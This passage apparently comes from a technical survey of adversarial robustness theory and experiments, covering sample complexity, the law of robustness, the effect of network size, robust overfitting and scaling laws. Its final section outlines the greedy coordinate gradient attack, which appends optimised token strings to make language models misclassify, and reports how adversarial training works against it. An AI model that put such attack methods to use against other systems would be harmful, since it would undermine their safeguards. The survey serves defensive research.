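Schmidt and colleagues prove that this many examples are enough for budgets up to 1/4, and that one example is enough for very small budgets. They also prove that no algorithm can do much better. With fewer than a constant times ε²√d/log d examples and a randomly drawn θ, the expected adversarial risk is at least (1 − 1/d)/2, which is barely below the risk of a constant classifier. The proof uses one fixed change per label, so the adversary does not need to see the classifier. *It Is All About Data* (2023), a survey, calls the difference between the two requirements the sample complexity gap.

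The results are compatible because they apply to different settings. A distribution-free bound gives a number of examples sufficient for every distribution, including the hardest. The table compares the two settings for linear classifiers with a fixed target error and budget, omitting constants and logarithms.

| | Ordinary learning | Robust learning |
|---|---|---|
| **The bell-curve data** | 1 | √d |
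| **The hardest distribution** | d | d |

For a CIFAR-10 image, d = 3,072 and the entries are 1, 55, 3,072 and 3,072. The bell-curve data need far fewer examples than the worst case in both columns, but the gap is smaller for robust learning. Real data sets also tend to be much easier than the worst case, so the first row may be the better guide to practice.

The gap also depends on the class of classifiers. In Schmidt and colleagues' second model, every input coordinate is +1 or −1 and is slightly more likely than not to match the label's pattern. Linear classifiers again need many more examples under attack than without one. But a classifier that first rounds every coordinate to +1 or −1 undoes any change smaller than 1, so it needs only as many examples as ordinary learning. Most MNIST pixels are nearly black or white, and adding such a rounding step to a network gave close to the best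 robustness then known at an attack budget of 0.1. The right kind of nonlinearity can therefore reduce the number of examples needed, even though it takes the learner outside the linear class.

Their experiments on images are consistent with this. Adversarial training on MNIST reached about 90% accuracy under attack, with only a small gap between training and test images. On CIFAR-10, the gap was about 50 percentage points, similar to the one Yin and colleagues cite, although the network classified about 87% of clean test images correctly. On SVHN, a set of house-number photographs, clean accuracy stopped improving with more data well before accuracy under attack did.

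### What this means for neural networks

The guarantee that robust learning needs no additional examples compares two worst cases, and both are uninformative for large networks. With CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images, 60d/n is below 1 only if the VC dimension d is below about 830. The networks that fitted random labels on all of these images almost certainly have a far larger VC dimension. A smaller constant would not help much, since any bound proportional to d has the same weakness. We therefore cannot determine from the theorem whether a given network needs more images to become robust, though the CIFAR-10 results suggest that it does.

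The guarantee also covers a vote of many RERMs, each fitted exactly, whereas adversarial training usually produces a single network that is only an approximate RERM. The impossibility result still applies in general to a single member of the class, though Montasser and colleagues left open whether it affects the network classes used in practice. Even a vote would, in theory, need on the order of d* training runs. For networks with threshold units, d* is at most polynomial in d, which is still prohibitive when d is in the millions.

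The theorem compares the learner's adversarial risk with R*, the lowest adversarial risk in the class. R* may be much higher than the lowest clean risk, so the theorem also does not guarantee that a robust classifier will be as accurate as an ordinary one.

Hanneke and Shaeiri ask whether a vote of networks, each adversarially trained on a random half of the data, would narrow the gap between training and test performance or reduce robust overfitting. An experiment could test this. The networks could be trained in parallel, whereas the boosting rounds in the 2019 learner must run in sequence. But each network would train on only half of the images, and the theory does not establish whether a vote of practical size would make up for that.

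## How large must a model be to fit data robustly?

Zhang and colleagues constructed a network that can fit any labels on n inputs of dimension d with only 2n + d parameters, or 103,072 for CIFAR-10. But the output of such a network may change sharply between neighbouring inputs, which makes it easy to attack. Fitting the same data with a function that changes slowly can take a much larger model. In 2021 Bubeck and Sellke proved a lower bound on the size of that model, which they called the law of robustness.

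### The law of robustness

The law applies to functions that fit noisy labels. Each label y lies between −1 and 1 and equals g(x) + z, where g(x) depends only on the input x and z is random noise. The noise level σ² is the average variance of z. No function can have an expected squared error below σ² on new data, but a function that memorises its training labels can have an error below σ² on the training sample.

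Suppose a class has p parameters, and consider every f in it whose mean squared error on the sample is at most σ² − η, for some η > 0. With high probability, the Lipschitz constants of all these functions are at least of order

$$\eta\sqrt{\frac{nd}{p}}$$

up to logarithmic factors. The inputs are scaled to have length about 1. Keeping the Lipschitz constant bounded as the data grow therefore takes on the order of nd parameters, about d times as many as fitting alone. For CIFAR-10, nd is 50,000 × 3,072, or about 154 million.

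| Parameters | √(nd/p) for CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|
| 103,072 (enough to fit any labels) | 39 |
| 1.65 million (the small Inception network) | 9.6 |
| 154 million | 1 |

These figures show how the bound scales, not actual Lipschitz constants. *A Law of Robustness for Log-Concave Covariates* (Peter, 2026) gives a version with explicit constants, which divides the bound by 512 and includes the logarithm. For the network in the first row, the result is below 0.04 even with η = 1. This bound rules nothing out, because inputs of length 1 are at most 2 apart, so any function that outputs both −1 and +1 on them has a Lipschitz constant of at least 1.

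### Where the factor d comes from

The proof counts functions. Writing each label as g(xᵢ) + zᵢ and expanding the square gives

$$\frac1n\sum_i(y_i-f(x_i))^2=\frac1n\sum_i z_i^2-\frac2n\sum_i z_i\big(f(x_i)-g(x_i)\big)+\frac1n\sum_i\big(f(x_i)-g(x_i)\big)^2$$

The first term is close to σ² and the last is never negative. To bring the total down to σ² − η, the average of zᵢ(f(xᵢ) − g(xᵢ)) must be at least about η/2. The function g doesn't depend on the noise in the sample, so the average of zᵢg(xᵢ) is close to zero. The outputs of f must therefore correlate with the noise.

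A slowly changing function rarely does this by luck. In high dimensions, a function with Lipschitz constant L is nearly constant on most inputs, and its value typically varies by only about L/√d. For L = 1 and d = 3,072, that is 0.018. The probability that one fixed function correlates with the noise by η/2 is at most about

$$\exp\!\Big(-C\,\frac{nd\,\eta^2}{L^2}\Big)$$

for some constant C. A class with p parameters has a cover of roughly e^p functions, ignoring a logarithm in the exponent. For one of them to succeed, p must be at least of order ndη²/L², and solving for L gives the law.

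### What the assumptions do

The law assumes that labels are noisy, because without noise a function with a small Lipschitz constant might fit any number of examples perfectly. Wu, Huang and Zhang (2022), in *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry*, defend this assumption by citing an estimate that 3.3% of the data in the most-cited data sets is inaccurate or mislabelled. If each label of ±1 flips with that probability, σ² is about 0.13. Since η cannot exceed σ², the bound is at most about an eighth of its value for η = 1. The law does not apply to a model that does not fit the noise, however few parameters it has.

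**Isoperimetry.** This is the condition that every Lipschitz function is nearly constant on most inputs:

$$\Pr\big(|f(x)-\mathbb{E}f|\ge t\big)\;\le\;2\exp\!\Big(-\frac{d\,t^2}{2cL^2}\Big)$$

for some constant c. Gaussian inputs satisfy it, as do inputs spread evenly over a sphere. Peter shows that a weaker condition, which allows heavier tails, gives the same bound for models with at most about 15 parameters per example. For much larger models, Peter's bound falls to order η√d·n/p, which reaches 1 at n√d parameters up to constants and logarithms, or 2.8 million for CIFAR-10. Peter also constructs heavy-tailed data for which this weaker bound has the right order when the model is extremely large.

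The law of robustness assumes that the weights grow at most polynomially with n and d, since otherwise no finite cover exists. Bubeck and Sellke constructed three-layer networks with unbounded weights that violate the law. *A law of robustness for two-layer neural networks with arbitrary weights* (Shmalo, 2026) proves the law without this assumption for two-layer ReLU networks, up to a logarithmic factor, when the inputs are Gaussian or lie on a sphere. Each ReLU unit puts a crease in the function along a hyperplane. Creases on different hyperplanes cannot cancel at a typical point, so if the function has Lipschitz constant L, its slope changes by at most 2L across each crease. The same function can therefore be described with bounded weights, whatever the original weights were.

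### Effective dimension

Real images do not spread out in all 3,072 directions. If they lie close to a lower-dimensional surface, the dimension of that surface is the better choice for d. For CIFAR-10, nd falls from 154 million to 5 million with 100 effective dimensions, and to 500,000 with ten.

Wu and colleagues dropped isoperimetry and assumed only that the inputs lie in a ball of radius 1. A function with Lipschitz constant L may then vary by an amount of order L instead of L/√d, and the bound becomes η√(n/p). They therefore suggest that on the order of n parameters may be enough, and note that a model with about a million parameters can fit CIFAR-10 robustly.

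This does not follow, because the stronger lower bound still holds for isoperimetric data even though a weaker one covers every distribution. They appear to confuse the number of neurons with the number of parameters when they claim that the bound is tight. The two-layer result they cite, as Shmalo states it, divides n by the number of neurons, and each neuron has about d parameters.

The million-parameter model doesn't contradict the original law either. If a typical pixel value is about 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, then after scaling images to length 1, the usual budget of 8/255 per pixel allows moves of at most about 0.06. A score of ±1 keeps its sign under such a move if the model's Lipschitz constant is below 16, so the constant doesn't need to be 1. With a million parameters, the law requires a constant of at least roughly √(nd/p) = 12, which is below 16.

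Wu and colleagues also give a bound that holds for models of any size. Any function that fits the noise must have a Lipschitz constant of order at least ηn^(1/d). As n grows, points in the same ball lie closer together, so the function must change more quickly to fit noisy labels that differ between neighbours. For CIFAR-10, n^(1/d) is barely above 1 with d = 3,072 and about 3 with ten effective dimensions, so this bound matters only when the dimension is low.

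They conclude that a smaller training set may improve robustness when n is very large compared with the dimension. But one could also keep the data and stop the model from fitting the noise.

### Is a large enough model robust?

The law gives a necessary size, and for some data a network of about that size is enough for a smooth fit. Shmalo describes a two-layer ReLU network with 2n hidden units that fits well-separated points in high dimensions with a Lipschitz constant that does not grow with n.

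A simpler network illustrates the idea for random points on a sphere of radius 1, which are nearly perpendicular. Each training input xᵢ has its own hidden unit, which computes 2·max(0, xᵢ·x − 1/2) and whose outgoing weight is the label yᵢ. The unit outputs 1 at xᵢ and 0 at the other training inputs, so the network fits every label. Only a few units can be active at any point, which limits the network's slope. The network has n units with about d weights each, or roughly nd parameters.

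Training may not find such a network. Peter reports 2023 results by Bombari and colleagues on two simplified kinds of network. Random features models keep the hidden layer at its random initial values and train only the output weights. These models were not robust at any size. Neural tangent kernel models approximate a network by a linear function of its weights, and some of them became robust once p was of order nd. So whether size helps depends on the architecture, even in these simple cases.

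### A law for classifiers

The Lipschitz constant is a poor measure of a classifier's robustness. The label jumps at the decision boundary, so the classifier has no finite Lipschitz constant. Its score can have one, but dividing the score by 1,000 makes that constant 1,000 times smaller without changing any prediction. In *The Price of Robustness* (March 2026), von Berg, Fono and colleagues replaced the Lipschitz constant with class stability, S(f), the average distance from an input to the nearest point that f labels differently.

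Their law covers finite classes, with p = ln|F| in place of the number of parameters. It assumes isoperimetry, mild conditions on the regions, p ≥ n, a large enough sample, and an error rate of at least η for even the best member of the class on new data. With high probability, every classifier whose training error is lower than that best error rate by at least η has

$$S(f)\;<\;\max\left\{\frac{3K}{\eta}\sqrt{\frac{c\,p}{nd}},\;\sqrt{\frac{8c}{d}\ln\frac{6K}{\eta}}\right\}$$

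where K is an absolute constant. High stability again requires p to be of order nd. When p is close to n, S(f) is at most of order 1/√d.

Class stability has a direct link to adversarial risk. With two labels, an adversary can fool f on any input that lies within the budget of the boundary, because it can choose which side the input ends up on. Since the average distance is S(f), at most a share S(f)/ε of the inputs can lie at distance ε or more, so under a Euclidean budget of ε

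$$R_\varepsilon(f)\;\ge\;1-\frac{S(f)}{\varepsilon}$$

A classifier with a stability of 0.02 therefore fails on at least half of the data at a budget of 0.04. High stability does not guarantee robustness in the same way. If half of the inputs lie 0.01 from the boundary and the other half lie 1 away, the stability S(f) is about 0.5, but an adversary with a budget of 0.02 can fool the classifier on half of the data. A stable classifier may also predict the wrong labels.

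For networks with real-valued weights, which form infinite classes, von Berg and colleagues use a different measure, the average size of the score divided by its Lipschitz constant. They need it because a cover of the scores gives little information about the classifiers. For example, the scores 0.001·tanh(x) and −0.001·tanh(x) have almost the same weight but opposite predictions. They prove that the ratio is also small unless p is of order nd. But the ratio is only a lower bound on S(f). A score with one very steep stretch far from the boundary has a small ratio and may still be stable, so the law for networks is weaker than the law for finite classes.

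### From the law to adversarial risk

The robustness guaranteed at a training input depends on the ratio of the classifier's score to its Lipschitz constant. If a classifier scores an input at +1 and has Lipschitz constant L, the adversary must move the input by at least 1/L to change the predicted label. A small Lipschitz constant does not guarantee accuracy on new inputs, because a classifier with a small constant can still fit random labels on training inputs that are far apart. Its adversarial empirical risk is then zero for small budgets, while its adversarial risk is at least 1/2.

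Bubeck and Sellke left the connection between their law and robust generalisation as an open problem. More, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Does Order Matter*, took it up in February 2026 for the squared loss. If f has Lipschitz constant L, an attack within budget ε moves its output by at most Lε, so

$$\hat R_\varepsilon(f)\;\le\;\Big(\sqrt{\hat R(f)}+L\varepsilon\Big)^2$$

The adversarial risk is never below the noise level σ². Suppose σ² = 0.25, f fits its sample perfectly, L = 1 and ε = 0.1. Then the adversarial empirical risk is at most 0.01, so the gap between the two risks is at least 0.24. This gap comes from fitting noise and would exist without an adversary.

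More and colleagues then combine the gap with bounds on Rademacher complexity. For the whole class of Lipschitz functions, they recover the order n^(1/d) of Wu and colleagues. For functions with a small adversarial loss on the population, they obtain a bound on L that depends on the budget. As n grows, this bound levels off at

$$\frac{\sigma-\sqrt{\sigma^2-\eta}}{\varepsilon}$$

so for very large samples it is weaker than n^(1/d), which applies to the same functions. Neither bound involves the number of parameters. The work therefore relates smoothness to the generalisation gap but does not show that a larger model has a lower adversarial risk.

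### Tasks that are easy until someone attacks

The law is about fitting noise. Other work examines whether robust classification needs a richer class when the labels have a clear pattern. *Adversarial Robustness May Be at Odds With Simplicity* (Nakkiran, 2019) gives two tasks on which simple classifiers do well on clean data but only more complex ones are robust.

In Nakkiran's first example, each of d coordinates equals the label, ±1, with probability 0.51 and its opposite otherwise. The adversary can change every coordinate by up to 1/2. With 100,000 coordinates, the sum is typically within a few hundred of 2,000 times the label, so its sign is almost always right, but the adversary can shift the sum by 50,000. A linear classifier that uses a single coordinate withstands the attack, since a change of 1/2 cannot flip that coordinate's sign, but it errs 49% of the time. Linear classifiers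 thus have to trade accuracy for robustness. Rounding each coordinate to ±1 before summing, as in the similar model of Schmidt and colleagues, gives both. Nakkiran concludes that the trade-off seen in practice may come from the classifiers people use rather than from the task.

Rounding adds little computation, so the second task makes the robust solution much harder to compute. The input contains a string of random bits and one extra coordinate, equal to ε times the label. The label is a function of the bits that no program of reasonable size can compute much better than by guessing. A randomly chosen function has this property. On clean data, a classifier only has to read the extra coordinate. An adversary with budget ε can erase that coordinate, so a robust classifier must compute the label from the bits, which takes time exponential in their number.

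Nakkiran acknowledges that such a function is unlikely to occur in nature, and suggests one that is only too hard for networks of a given size. The example proves that robustness can require exponentially more complexity, but not that it does for photographs. *Generalizability of Neural Networks Minimizing Empirical Risk Based on Expressive Ability* (2025) argues that networks trained to minimise the empirical risk fit simple features first and neglect complex robust ones.

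### Networks of exponential size

*Why Robust Generalization in Deep Learning is Difficult* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2022) compares the network size needed for robustness on a training set with the size needed on new data. It assumes that inputs with two different labels are separated by a fixed distance, so that a robust classifier exists. The table leaves out constants and logarithms.

| Goal | Sufficient number of parameters | Necessary number of parameters |
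|---|---|---|
| Zero adversarial training error on n examples | nd | √(nd) |
| Low adversarial risk | exponential in d | exponential in d |
| Low adversarial risk, data on a k-dimensional surface | exponential in k | exponential in k |

For CIFAR-10, the first row gives a range from about 12,400 to 154 million. The result in the second row holds even if a linear classifier labels all the clean data correctly and the budget is arbitrarily small.

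A counting argument shows how this can happen. Suppose a flat boundary contains a grid of locations, five along each axis. Near each location is one input, either just above the boundary with label +1 or just below it with label −1. A linear classifier gets every input right. But the adversary can push each input onto its grid location, so a robust classifier must give that location the input's label. These labels can form any pattern, so a class that can fit every arrangement robustly must shatter the grid. Its VC dimension is then at least 5^(d−1), which is about 2 million for d = 10 and has more than 2,000 digits for d = 3,072. The VC dimension of a ReLU network grows only polynomially with its number of parameters, so the network needs exponentially many parameters in d.

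The exponent shrinks if the data have fewer effective dimensions, as the last row of the table shows. The base of the exponential also depends on how close the budget comes to the largest one that any classifier could withstand. For inputs in a unit cube whose labels are at least 2γ apart, and a budget of cγ with c below 1, Li and colleagues prove that a number of parameters of order

$$\Big(\frac{1}{(1-c)\,\gamma}\Big)^{d}$$

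is enough, up to logarithms. With γ = 0.1 and d = 10, this is about 10¹³ for c = 0.5 and 3 × 10¹⁰ for c = 0.1. The exponential disappears altogether if a flat boundary fits between the two labels with more than the budget to spare on each side, because a linear classifier is then robust.

Li and colleagues conjecture that robust accuracy drops on test images because networks have limited expressive power, rather than because the algorithms are poor. Their theorem supports this only weakly, since it shows that any network of moderate size fails to classify some arrangement of the data robustly, and photographs need not be arranged that way. They also prove that if the classes are assumed only to be separated, even accuracy on clean data requires exponentially large networks in the worst case. Yet ordinary networks classify clean photographs well, so natural images must be far easier than the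 worst case for clean accuracy, and they may be for robustness too.

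## What happens when larger networks are trained adversarially?

The theorems on network size describe worst cases, so only experiments can show how much a larger network gains on real images. Enlarging a class cannot raise its lowest adversarial empirical risk, but training may not reach that minimum, and low risk on training images may not carry over to new ones. In most experiments on images, larger networks are more robust. The size of the gain depends heavily on tuning, the amount of data and the attack used to measure it.

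### From narrow to wide networks

In 2017, Mądry and colleagues tested networks of different sizes on two data sets. On MNIST, they started with a tiny convolutional network, which slides small filters across the image, and kept doubling its size. The first version had 2 filters in one layer, 4 in the next and 64 ordinary hidden units. On CIFAR-10, they compared a standard residual network (ResNet) with a version whose layers had ten times as many filters. Making two successive layers ten times wider multiplies the number of weights between them by a hundred.

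When trained against PGD, the smallest networks gave every image the same label, although ordinary training could make the same networks accurate. This may be because an attack can't raise the loss of a network that ignores the image. If such a network gives each of ten labels a probability of 1/10, its cross-entropy is ln 10, or about 2.30. When a network is too small to get below 2.30 under attack, ignoring the image minimizes its loss under attack. For the same reason, the best threshold on the three-point data set with a budget of 1 was a constant classifier.

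As the networks grew, the adversarial training loss fell. Larger networks trained only on clean images were also slightly more resistant to one-step attacks, especially when the allowed perturbation was small. Adversarial examples made on one network transferred less well to another when the networks were larger.

Two early papers disputed the value of capacity. *Predicting Adversarial Examples with High Confidence* (2018) argues that the networks of Mądry and colleagues do not use the capacity they already have, and that surplus capacity makes a network less robust. *Towards Understanding Adversarial Examples Systematically* (2019) widened a seven-layer network and found that the apparent gain in robustness disappeared under the Carlini–Wagner attack, which uses numerical optimisation to search for a change to the input that fools the network. A network can look robust merely because the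 attack on it is weak, but later experiments with stronger attacks still found that larger networks are more robust.

### Depth and weak attacks

Xie and Yuille (2019), in *Intriguing properties of adversarial training at scale*, varied the depth of residual networks on ImageNet. They trained against a 30-step attack and tested with 2,000 steps, using a budget of 16 on the scale from 0 to 255. Going from 152 to 338 layers raised accuracy under attack by 2.4 percentage points, but it raised the clean accuracy of ordinarily trained networks by only 0.5 points. Accuracy under attack was still rising at 638 layers, well past the depth where ordinarily trained networks stopped improving. The deepest adversarially trained network also classified 68.7% of clean images correctly, 6.1 points more than the one with 152 layers.

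Xie and Yuille suggest that even a network with 152 layers underfits adversarial images. Their attacker had to make the network predict one randomly chosen wrong label out of 999, which is harder than making it predict any wrong label. Their accuracies are therefore not comparable with most others on ImageNet, but their comparison of networks of different depths is fair.

They also showed how misleading a weak attack can be. The table compares two runs that differ only in the number of attack steps used in training. Both used adversarial logit pairing, a variant of adversarial training that penalises differences between a network's scores on the clean and altered versions of an image.

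| Attack steps in training | Accuracy, 10-step attack | Accuracy, 2,000-step attack |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 47.3% | 3.3% |
| 30 | 48.8% | 23.0% |

The 10-step test makes the two networks look about equally robust, but one of them has almost no robustness. A difference of two or three points between a small and a large network is therefore weak evidence that one is more robust, unless the attack is strong.

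Depth and width contribute unequally to robustness, so the number of parameters does not fully predict it. *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* (2020) varied depth and width in wide residual networks trained on CIFAR-10. A WRN-28-20 is such a network with 28 layers, each 20 times the standard width. A WRN-46-15, which is deeper and narrower, took about as long to train and was 0.96 percentage points more accurate under attack, or 0.66 points when both networks were trained on additional images.

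### Why a wider network may be less stable

Wu, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Do Wider Neural Networks Really Help Adversarial Robustness?*, questioned whether width helps in every respect. (This is a different group from the one that studied the law of robustness without isoperimetry.) They split the training objective into the loss on clean inputs and the increase that an attack causes:

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big[L(\theta,x_i,y_i)+\lambda\max_{\delta\in S}\big(L(\theta,x_i+\delta,y_i)-L(\theta,x_i,y_i)\big)\Big]$$

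When λ = 1, the clean losses cancel, leaving the adversarial empirical risk. A larger λ puts more weight on keeping the loss steady within the budget. TRADES has a similar form, but its second term measures how much the predicted probabilities change.

A classifier withstands attacks on an input if it labels the clean input correctly and keeps that label for every perturbation within the budget. Wu and colleagues define perturbation stability as the share of inputs whose label doesn't change, whether or not it is correct. They used TRADES to train 34-layer networks of three widths on CIFAR-10, then attacked them with 20 steps and a budget of 8/255. The table shows the results for λ = 6, which the original TRADES paper recommends, and for the λ that gave each width its best accuracy under attack.

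| Width | λ | Clean accuracy | Stability | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 76.26% | 69.33% | 47.81% |
| 1 | 9 (best) | 73.78% | 71.92% | 48.01% |
| 5 | 6 | 84.44% | 68.27% | 54.45% |
| 5 | 12 (best) | 81.59% | 72.00% | 55.61% |
| 10 | 6 | 84.90% | 67.25% | 54.18% |
| 10 | 18 (best) | 82.21% | 72.04% | 56.43% |

At λ = 6, stability fell as width grew, and the widest network was no more robust than the middle one. With the best λ for each width, the widest network was the most robust. Tuning mattered even more in ordinary adversarial training. At width 10, raising λ from 1 to 2 increased accuracy under attack from 50.12% to 55.78%, while going from width 1 to width 10 at λ = 1 gained only about two points. An experiment that uses the same settings for every size can therefore greatly understate the benefit of a larger network.

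Stability falls partly because the definition counts an input as stable even if the network always gives it the same wrong label. In the TRADES results for λ = 6, 21.5% of images were stable but wrong at width 1, and 13.1% at width 10. Of the clean images that each network classified correctly, the wide network still classified 63.8% correctly under attack, and the narrow one 62.7%. But in ordinary adversarial training with λ = 1, the wide network was worse by this measure too, at 58.5% against 62.1%.

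Wu and colleagues also offer a theoretical explanation. For a network with H layers of width m, they prove that the slope of the loss near an input is at most of order √(mH). The proof assumes that training moves the weights only slightly from their random starting values. This upper bound rises with width, which does not prove that the slope does, but they measured the slope during training and found larger values in wider networks. This is compatible with the law of robustness, under which a large network can be smooth but need not be.

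Tuning λ on a wide network takes a lot of computing time. One proposal is to tune it on a narrow network, record the ratio between the clean loss and the increase in loss under attack, and then adjust λ continuously while training a wider network to keep that ratio. At width 10, this method reached 56.46% accuracy after 50 hours of computing, while trying six values of λ took 192 hours and reached 56.43%.

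The advantage of width in these experiments does not come from a weak attack. With the best of three values of λ for each network, increasing the width from 1 to 10 raised accuracy by 8.4 points under the 20-step attack and by 9.8 points under FAB, an attack that looks for the smallest change that causes an error. This weakens the objection from the Carlini–Wagner results, at least for adversarially trained networks on CIFAR-10.

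### Robust overfitting

All these results depend on when training stops, because of robust overfitting. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) coined the term in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* and found that the adversarial training loss keeps falling after accuracy under attack on test images has peaked. On CIFAR-10, they trained for 200 passes over the data and first reduced the learning rate halfway through. Accuracy under attack peaked shortly after that reduction.

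The table gives the error rate under attack at the best point in training and at the end. The attack budget is 4/255 for ImageNet and 8/255 for the other datasets.

| Data set | Lowest test error under attack | Final test error under attack | Increase in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 39.0% | 45.6% | 6.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | 43.2% | 51.4% | 8.2 |
| CIFAR-100 | 71.9% | 78.6% | 6.7 |
| ImageNet | 62.7% | 85.5% | 22.8 |

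The ImageNet figure is less certain because the error still varied by about nine points from one pass to the next at the end of training. On CIFAR-10, the clean test error fell from 13.9% to 13.4% over the same period, so clean accuracy alone would have shown a slight improvement.

The remedy is to stop training early. Rice and colleagues set aside 1,000 CIFAR-10 training images and kept the version of a ResNet-18 that did best on them under attack. Its test error under attack was 46.9%, almost the same as the 46.7% of the best version in the whole run. Early stopping also moved ordinary PGD training ahead of TRADES, with an error of 43.2% at its best point compared with 45.0% for TRADES under the same attack. Much of the progress attributed to newer algorithms had come from early stopping. Penalties on the weights and two standard kinds of data augmentation did no better than early stopping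 alone.

Rice and colleagues found that longer training eventually hurt robustness but larger networks did not. A simple account of capacity predicts that both should eventually hurt, because both let the classifier fit the sample more closely. Doubling the width of a 28-layer network from 10 to 20 reduced its lowest error under attack from 43.2% to 41.8% and its final error from 51.4% to 48.8%. Across a range of widths, the final error fell, rose and then fell again as width increased, a pattern called double descent that also occurs in ordinary training, but the lowest error during training kept falling. Robust overfitting still occurred at every width.

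These results also suggest that size helps for different reasons on different data. Xie and Yuille's networks on ImageNet seemed too small to fit the adversarial training images. On CIFAR-10, Xiao and colleagues found that a VGG-19 network can already fit its adversarial training images almost perfectly. The lowest adversarial empirical risk in the class is therefore already close to zero, so a still larger network must help by handling new images better.

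Adding training data can reduce error more than enlarging the network. Rice and colleagues used an ordinary classifier to label 500,000 additional images and added them to the CIFAR-10 training set. The lowest error of a ResNet-18 fell from about 46.7% to 40.2%, below the 41.8% of a much larger width-20 network trained without the extra images. Because the labels came from a classifier rather than from people, the improvement came mainly from the additional images themselves. The ResNet-18's error fluctuated widely late in training, so choosing a good stopping point remained important.

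### Scaling laws for images

Separating the effects of size and data requires varying both. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) did so in 238 training runs on CIFAR-10, reported in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*. They used wide residual networks with 6 million to 316 million parameters and, for the runs used to fit the scaling laws, 5 million to 100 million images from generative models. With few exceptions, they trained each network on each image only once. They also varied the quality of the images, as measured by the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which is zero when generated and real images have the same statistics.

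One of their formulas for the test loss, at a fixed image quality, is

$$L(N,D)=\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}}+\frac{B}{D^{\beta}}+E$$

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training images. The first term shrinks with a larger network and the second with more data, while E remains however large both become. In a fuller version, B and E also depend on image quality.

The formula shows how best to divide a computing budget. The cost of training is close to 7,822 × N × D arithmetic operations, so a larger network means fewer images. Minimising the loss at a fixed cost gives

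$$\frac{\alpha A}{N^{\alpha}}=\frac{\beta B}{D^{\beta}},\qquad N\propto C^{\,\beta/(\alpha+\beta)},\qquad D\propto C^{\,\alpha/(\alpha+\beta)}$$

where C is the total amount of computing. For high-quality images, the fitted exponents were 0.48 for N and 0.52 for D. With 100 times as much computing, the best network is about 9 times larger and trains on about 11 times as many images. When the images were poor, a simpler fit gave exponents of 0.73 and 0.27, because more bad images add little.

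By this rule, the earlier record holder, a network with 267 million parameters, was too large for the amount of compute used to train it. Bartoldson and colleagues used the same amount of compute to train a network with 79 million parameters on more images. It reached 71.59% under AutoAttack, compared with 70.69% for the larger network. Their best result was 73.71%, from a WRN-94-16 trained on 500 million samples. This is three points above the 70.69% they treat as the earlier record, though a modified architecture had already reached 71.07%.

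The experiments may understate the value of size because they gave the stability term in TRADES a weight of 5 at every width, whereas Wu and colleagues found that wider networks need a larger weight. However, Wu and colleagues trained on only 50,000 images, and the best weight may differ with hundreds of millions.

### The predicted ceiling

The fitted curves level off at about 90% accuracy under attack, even with unlimited computing and perfect synthetic images. Reaching human performance, which Bartoldson and colleagues also put at about 90%, would take roughly 10³⁰ operations, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading processors of 2024. Their own record took somewhat more than 10²¹ operations, so the forecast extends the curve over nearly nine orders of magnitude. A small error in the fitted exponents would greatly change the number of operations required. The forecast also assumes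 the same kind of network and the same training method.

To find out why there should be a ceiling, three members of the team labelled the 2,629 altered test images that their best network had misclassified. They were right about 64% of the time, roughly 25 percentage points less often than on the clean versions. If people labelled all the other altered images correctly, their average accuracy on the whole test set would be 90.46%, very close to the predicted ceiling.

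Bartoldson and colleagues judged 727 of the altered images invalid, based on answers from the three people and GPT-4. Some no longer showed any clear object. In 39% of the invalid images, most of the people chose the same wrong label as the network, as if the image now showed a different object. Without the invalid images, the network's accuracy rises to 79.49% and the estimate for people rises to 96.46%.

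The usual budget of 8/255 is therefore large enough to make some of the original labels wrong. Pydi and Jog found that CIFAR-10 images with different labels are much farther apart than this budget requires. The two findings are compatible because an attack can change what a person sees in a picture without bringing it close to any other picture in the data set.

The match between the two 90% figures may be partly a coincidence. The people saw images designed to fool one particular network, and an attack designed to fool people might lower their accuracy further. An attack on a more robust network would also produce different images. Three members of the research team are too few to estimate human accuracy precisely.

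### The records in 2026

RobustBench is a public leaderboard that tests defended networks with AutoAttack. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reviewed its entries in July 2026. The table compares the leaderboard's records with earlier results at nearly the same budgets. The earlier results slightly overstate robustness because they come from weaker PGD attacks.

| Data set | Budget | Earlier accuracy under attack | Record in July 2026 |
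|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 45.8% (2017) | 75.28% |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 37.3% (2020) | 62.12% |

The CIFAR-10 record is 1.57 points above Bartoldson and colleagues' result and almost 15 points below their predicted ceiling. The record network is a WRN-94-16, the same depth and width as theirs, with a modification called MeanSparse, so the latest gain did not come from size. The record fits their forecast of slow progress but is only weak evidence for it, because the newest CIFAR-10 networks on the list date from 2024. Bartoldson and colleagues made no forecast for ImageNet, and they caution that their law needs testing on other data and architectures.

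Robustness still lowers clean accuracy. The robust network that holds the CIFAR-10 record labels 93.6% of clean images correctly, while the best ordinary network reaches 99.5%. On ImageNet, Bunzel compared each robust network with an ordinary one of the same architecture and found an average drop of 8.5 points. The average drop on CIFAR-10 was 7.6 points, but more than half of those comparisons used a related architecture because no exact match was available.

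### Language models

For language models, size alone gives less protection. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, 2025) studied Pythia models with 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters and Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 14 billion. Most of the tasks were classification with two labels, such as recognising spam or judging whether a film review is positive. The attacker adds a short string of tokens (words or pieces of words) to the text. In the main attack, greedy coordinate gradient, the string starts as ten arbitrary tokens. The attacker uses gradients to find promising replacements for single tokens, keeps the best one and repeats.

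Howe and colleagues counted an attack as successful if the model was right before it and wrong afterwards, which removes most of the advantage a larger model gets from being more accurate. Without adversarial training, the effect of size varied from task to task. On film reviews, the attack succeeded almost every time against the smallest Pythia model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. On spam, a model with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to fool than one with 124 million. On a task that compares the lengths of two words, size made no difference. The trends were even less clear for Qwen2.5.

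They then trained the models in rounds. In each round, they attacked the current model, added 200 new adversarial examples to a pool, and trained on 1,000 examples drawn from the pool and from clean data. On several tasks, the attack's success rate fell from above 90% to below 20% within five rounds. Larger models needed fewer rounds to reach a given level of robustness, but each round took so much more compute that they needed more in total.

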